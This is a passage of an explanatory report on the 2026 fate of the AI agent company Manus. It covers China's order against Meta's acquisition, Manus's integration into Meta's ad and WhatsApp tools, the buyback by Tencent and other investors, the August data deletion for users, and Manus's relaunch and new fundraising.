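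Chinese officials and state media played down the wider consequences. The day after the order, Lin said only that the government decides on foreign investment according to law. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the decision did not stop AI companies from going abroad. Earlier in April the commerce ministry had said it supported cross-border business as long as companies followed the proper procedures, but the NDRC did not explain what Manus should have done differently.

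Investors had reason to worry. Ren (2026) sided with Xi in the column *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened*, but described "shock waves through the venture capital world" and recalled how Beijing stopped the $34 billion share listing of the financial company Ant Group in 2020, at the start of a long crackdown on technology companies.

According to Morgan Lewis, investors in companies with Chinese founders often ask them to close their Chinese offices, move key staff abroad and stop serving Chinese customers to satisfy American rules. But officials in Beijing can see these steps as a coordinated effort to take technology out of the country. Small shareholders are also at risk, because they can lose their chance to sell and have too little control to influence how the company deals with regulators.

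The firm also expects the order to affect American policy. If China can still undo the sale of a company that has moved abroad, US officials may conclude that the company is still Chinese. That would weaken the argument by Benchmark's lawyers that Manus was not technically Chinese. This is still a prediction, and Beijing's claim of authority does not by itself make a company Chinese under any of the American tests.

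Relocation may still protect some companies. Morgan Lewis argues that China's power to enforce such an order depends on what the parties still have in the country, such as family, employees, suppliers or sales. A founder with no relatives there and a buyer with no Chinese business would be much harder to pressure than Xiao and Ji, who were reportedly unable to leave China.

China has since gained more power to intervene earlier. New regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026, and Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* describes them as giving the state sweeping authority over investment abroad by companies and individuals in China. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* reports that some observers suspect the Manus case helped prompt them, although neither the regulations' text nor the official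 explanations mention it. With these powers, officials could try to stop a startup from moving its business abroad while its founders and engineers are still in China.

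## The Manus team and product under Meta and after the separation

### The December promises

Manus kept two of its December 2025 promises under Meta by continuing to sell its own subscriptions and staying in Singapore. Meta added the agent to several business tools, as planned, though apparently not to the Meta AI assistant. It is harder to tell whether Manus kept control of its own decisions.

The subscription business grew faster under Meta than it had before the sale. By June 2026 its annual recurring revenue was between $400 million and $500 million, up from $100 million when Meta bought it, according to a Chinese business newspaper cited in 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) puts it at about $500 million, citing the technology news site The Information. The 20% monthly growth Manus reported in December would have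 tripled its revenue in six months, but by these figures it grew four- or fivefold.

凤凰网 adds that Meta's advertising system contributed to the growth, but does not explain how. Meta may have promoted Manus to new customers, or advertisers may have signed up after finding the agent in their ad tools. Some of the growth might therefore not continue without Meta.

Despite Xiao's promise that Manus would make decisions as before, Meta merged Manus's employees, executives and technology into its own organisation, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Manus still seems to have had some freedom in February, when it launched a major feature on Telegram, a competitor of Meta's WhatsApp. Many later features served Meta's advertisers.

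### Manus in Meta's business tools

The Telegram feature let users give Manus tasks in an ordinary chat. Manus announced it on 16 February for all subscription tiers and described it as the full agent, with the same tools and ability to work through many steps. The company planned to add WhatsApp, Line, Slack and Discord "very soon".

Manus became available in WhatsApp Business, the version of the app for companies. According to Manus's help pages, a shop owner could forward a customer's message to Manus, which would check the calendar, look up prices and draft a reply. The owner could also send a voice note and get back a to-do list. The Manus integration was separate from Meta's own business agents, which talk to customers directly.

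Meta also added Manus to Ads Manager, its software for running ads on Facebook and Instagram. Users noticed a Manus shortcut in the Ads Manager menu on 21 February, according to PPC Land (2026). On 18 March Manus announced a test version of a connector that could read a company's advertising data. Advertisers could use it to ask how much they had spent last month, compare campaigns or schedule a weekly report. The connector could not change a campaign, so people had to act on its advice themselves.

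A similar connector covered Instagram's Creator Marketplace, where brands look for people to promote their products. It worked in 18 countries and used Meta's data about each creator's audience, including age, gender and location, according to The Keyword's *Meta Connects Manus to Instagram Creator Marketplace*. Social Media Today reported Meta's announcement of these business tools but warned that AI agents still needed a lot of human checking, since a business could send customers wrong information or waste its advertising budget.

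These tools were useful, but Manus may not have needed to be owned by Meta to build them. The ads connector used Meta's official programming interface, and by July Meta was offering outside AI agents even more access. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) describes the service, which lets any compatible agent manage advertising as well as read the data.

If users joined Manus through Facebook, Meta shared information with it from Accounts Center, where people manage their accounts on Meta's apps, according to Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center*. The help page gave personalising the service as the purpose but did not specify which information Meta shared. Sharing this information was a small step towards the agents Zuckerberg wanted, which would know their users well.

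Meta does not seem to have carried out its consumer plans for Manus. It rebuilt the Meta AI assistant and added its own Muse Spark model. Meta had also counted Manus among its future AI subscriptions, but by July it was selling Meta One, a subscription with extra tools and AI features across its apps. Zuckerberg presented Meta One to investors without mentioning Manus.

### The separation in June

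Meta began separating the two companies' systems about five weeks after China's prohibition order. It blocked Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped Meta employees from using Manus for internal projects. In a June Bloomberg story on The Edge Singapore, sources said the block had been in place "since the start of the month". *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) gave the same timing on 11 June. Some accounts date the block to 11 or 15 June, but those appear to be the dates of news reports.

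An internal memo told Meta employees to move existing projects to Meta's own systems and start nothing new on Manus. The memo called this "sunsetting" Manus, a term that usually means retiring a product, but it applied only to use inside Meta. Outside customers could still use and pay for the agent.

Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off* reported that Meta had finished separating its operations from Manus. That was premature, because Bloomberg's sources described the measures as another step towards a split. Meta still owned Manus, which still held user data from its months under Meta.

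The sale was hard to reverse because Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had already received their money. These payments are further evidence that Meta had completed the purchase. Manus later told users that Meta had acquired it on 29 December 2025, the day of the announcement.

### Who bought Manus back

At first the founders looked for a way to buy the company back themselves. In June, Bloomberg reported that one option was to raise about $1 billion to do so.

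By 19 June The Information was reporting a different plan, in which early investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG would buy Manus back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). That could have prepared it for a stock market listing in Hong Kong.

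In July the *Financial Times* and then Reuters reported that Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026) reported that the group would pay Meta at least $2 billion. In August a source close to Manus told Caixin that the three investors had bought the shares back for $2 billion, according to 财新网's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Two days later *Nikkei Asia* still described Tencent's purchase as upcoming. The investors had probably agreed on the deal by mid-August, but it is unclear whether they had completed it.

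The $1 billion plan and the $2 billion plan may be compatible. The founders had presumably received money from the sale too, and they could have combined some of it with $1 billion from new investors. They may also have failed to raise enough and let the early investors take over.

The three investors could not have covered the whole price from their sale proceeds, because Benchmark and the founders had also owned part of Manus. Either other shareholders contributed, or the three investors added money and ended up with larger stakes. Tencent has become the largest shareholder, which suggests that the three added money. None of these reports names Benchmark as a buyer, so it may have kept its profit and left.

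How much Meta recovered is not public. If press reports are right, it got back roughly what it had paid and did not benefit from Manus's growth. When Meta bought Manus, $2 billion was about 20 times Manus's annual recurring revenue; by June it was only four or five times. Meta was in a poor position to ask for more, because China had ordered it to give up the company and the early investors were obvious buyers. A return at the original price also fits China's requirement to restore the earlier situation.

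### What happened to users in August

Manus announced on 11 August, in *A Note to Our Users* (2026), that it would soon be independent again and would delete some users' data dating from 29 December 2025 onwards. Those users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back it up. They would then lose access for two days, and from 25 August they could restore their data. Other users could carry on as normal.

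The effect depended on when someone opened their account and started paying. This table covers the affected personal accounts, based on Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026).

| Account | Manus Pro subscription | What Manus deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before 29 December, with no paid plan or one started before then | Kept, with a month's extra credits for paying users | Tasks created or changed since 29 December, and connections to other services |
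| Opened before 29 December, with a paid plan started since | Cancelled, with a partial refund | Tasks created or changed since 29 December, and connections to other services |
| Opened since 29 December, or with an email address or other user details changed since | Cancelled, with a partial refund | The whole account |

Manus gave people with cancelled subscriptions free access until the deletion began. It automatically refunded the unused part of each subscription. For accounts it deleted completely, it also refunded leftover credits and other balances. According to Manus' *Service Change Overview*, Apple agreed to let Manus request refunds for App Store customers in one batch, so customers did not have to apply individually. Manus could not refund web domains because it had already paid the suppliers, but it held the domains until their owners restored their accounts.

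The outage lasted two days, but backing up could take several steps. Users who kept working after making a backup had to make another, and those whose entire accounts would be deleted needed a separate file to recover the account itself. Those who logged in only through Facebook first had to add another login method, because Manus was dropping Facebook login. In teams, only the owner could make and restore the backup. If the owner's personal account was due for complete deletion, the team's account was also deleted, including the accounts of colleagues who had joined earlier.

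The outage also harmed people who did not use Manus, because websites that affected customers had built and hosted with the agent went offline on 23 August, even if they used their own domain names. According to Botcrawl's *Manus Shutdown Will Take Customer Websites and Apps Offline*, the sites did not come back automatically two days later; their owners first had to restore the backup. Manus also closed customer support during the outage, leaving only its public help pages.

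Manus set no deadline for restoring data, but users could restore only what they had backed up during the backup period. The company offered returning users a bonus to compensate for the inconvenience.

Manus said the deletion was part of its separation from Meta and was needed to meet "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions". It ruled out a data breach. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026) pointed out that Manus named neither the jurisdictions nor the legal requirement.

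One possible reason Manus deleted data and then invited users to upload it again is that some countries' rules limited the transfer of personal data from a Meta company to one with new owners. Users who uploaded their own backups would be giving the data to the new company themselves. The Chinese order alone is a less likely explanation, because Manus would then probably have deleted all users' data. Many of the affected users were probably in America or Europe, since Manus gave the backup deadline in American and European time as well as Singapore time, but this is weak evidence.

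### Manus after its return to independence

Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September with its founding team still in charge. In its announcement, Manus called itself an "independent agent lab" and said its agent would more often act for users without waiting for instructions. It did not say whether Xiao and Ji were again free to leave China.

On 28 September, Manus released Manus 2.0 for users outside China, changing the software around the language models. Manus claims that on some tasks the new version uses 23.2% fewer tokens and works more than 28% faster, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*. These savings matter because Manus pays for other companies' models.

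Manus 2.0 can also make video clips and games. Deutscher lists Cloud Computer, a hosted machine that runs websites and long tasks while the user's own computer is off, as another new feature. But Manus was already refunding subscriptions to it in August, so it must be older than version 2.0.

Manus launched Cue the same day, a separate app for everyday personal tasks. It runs on phones and computers and shares its infrastructure with Manus. Users can give their agents an email account and a digital wallet, and the agents can coordinate larger jobs through a message board. An agent with a wallet can do more for its user, but its mistakes can also cost money.

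On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again. Bloomberg had reported in September that the deal would value Manus at about $4 billion, twice the reported buyback price. If the $4 billion includes the new money, Manus was worth about $3.5 billion before the round, so its owners had gained roughly $1.5 billion on paper in about two months.

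At $4 billion, investors were paying about eight times the run rate reported for June. AsiaOne still used that run rate in October, so it is hard to tell how well Manus has sold its subscriptions since losing Meta's support. A source told Reuters that the company would not start the process of listing in Hong Kong before 2027.

Manus also began to rebuild its business in China, after withdrawing from the country in 2025. It advertised 17 jobs in product development, engineering and operations, all based in Beijing, according to 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026). It was building a product team for the Chinese market and working with Chinese model developers.

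Manus will return to a market for agents that large Chinese technology companies and startups filled while it was away, and 凤凰网 expects the new team to take a long time to produce anything. The jobs and the investors also contradict Meta's December assurance that Manus would have no Chinese owners or operations.

### Meta's own agents

Meta has said little publicly about continuing without Manus. On 29 July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg spoke at length about agents in his opening remarks but did not mention Manus. He said Meta would soon have personal agents that worked around the clock on people's goals, from health to finances. He said these agents had to be easy enough for billions of people to use, whereas engineers had been willing to put effort into making coding agents work.

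By then Meta had a model that could run such an agent. Zuckerberg said its new Muse Spark 1.1 was good at operating computers and using tools, the abilities Manus had needed from Claude. Meta was also selling access to the model through a public API. But it still used other companies' models, and Li listed the cost of third-party AI tokens among the main reasons for Meta's rising expenses.

Meta's business agents had also moved beyond the simple questions they answered in January. By July, more than a million businesses were using them each week to talk to customers or complete sales. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, let its agent handle whole bookings on WhatsApp, from choosing a car to payment. For larger companies, Meta offered a platform that connects agents to outside systems such as Shopify for online shops and Zendesk for customer support, according to WhatsApp Business.

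Li had wanted Manus's technology for this kind of work. It is not publicly known whether Meta used any of it in its business agents before the separation or had to remove any afterwards.

Deutscher writes that Meta put more effort into its own agents after the Manus deal failed, which led to a personal agent app called Muse. Zuckerberg was already describing such an agent to investors two days after the prohibition order, so the loss of Manus may have sped up that work but did not start it. Meta had released Muse by September, and Manus launched Cue for much the same purpose later that month, so the two companies now compete for the same users.
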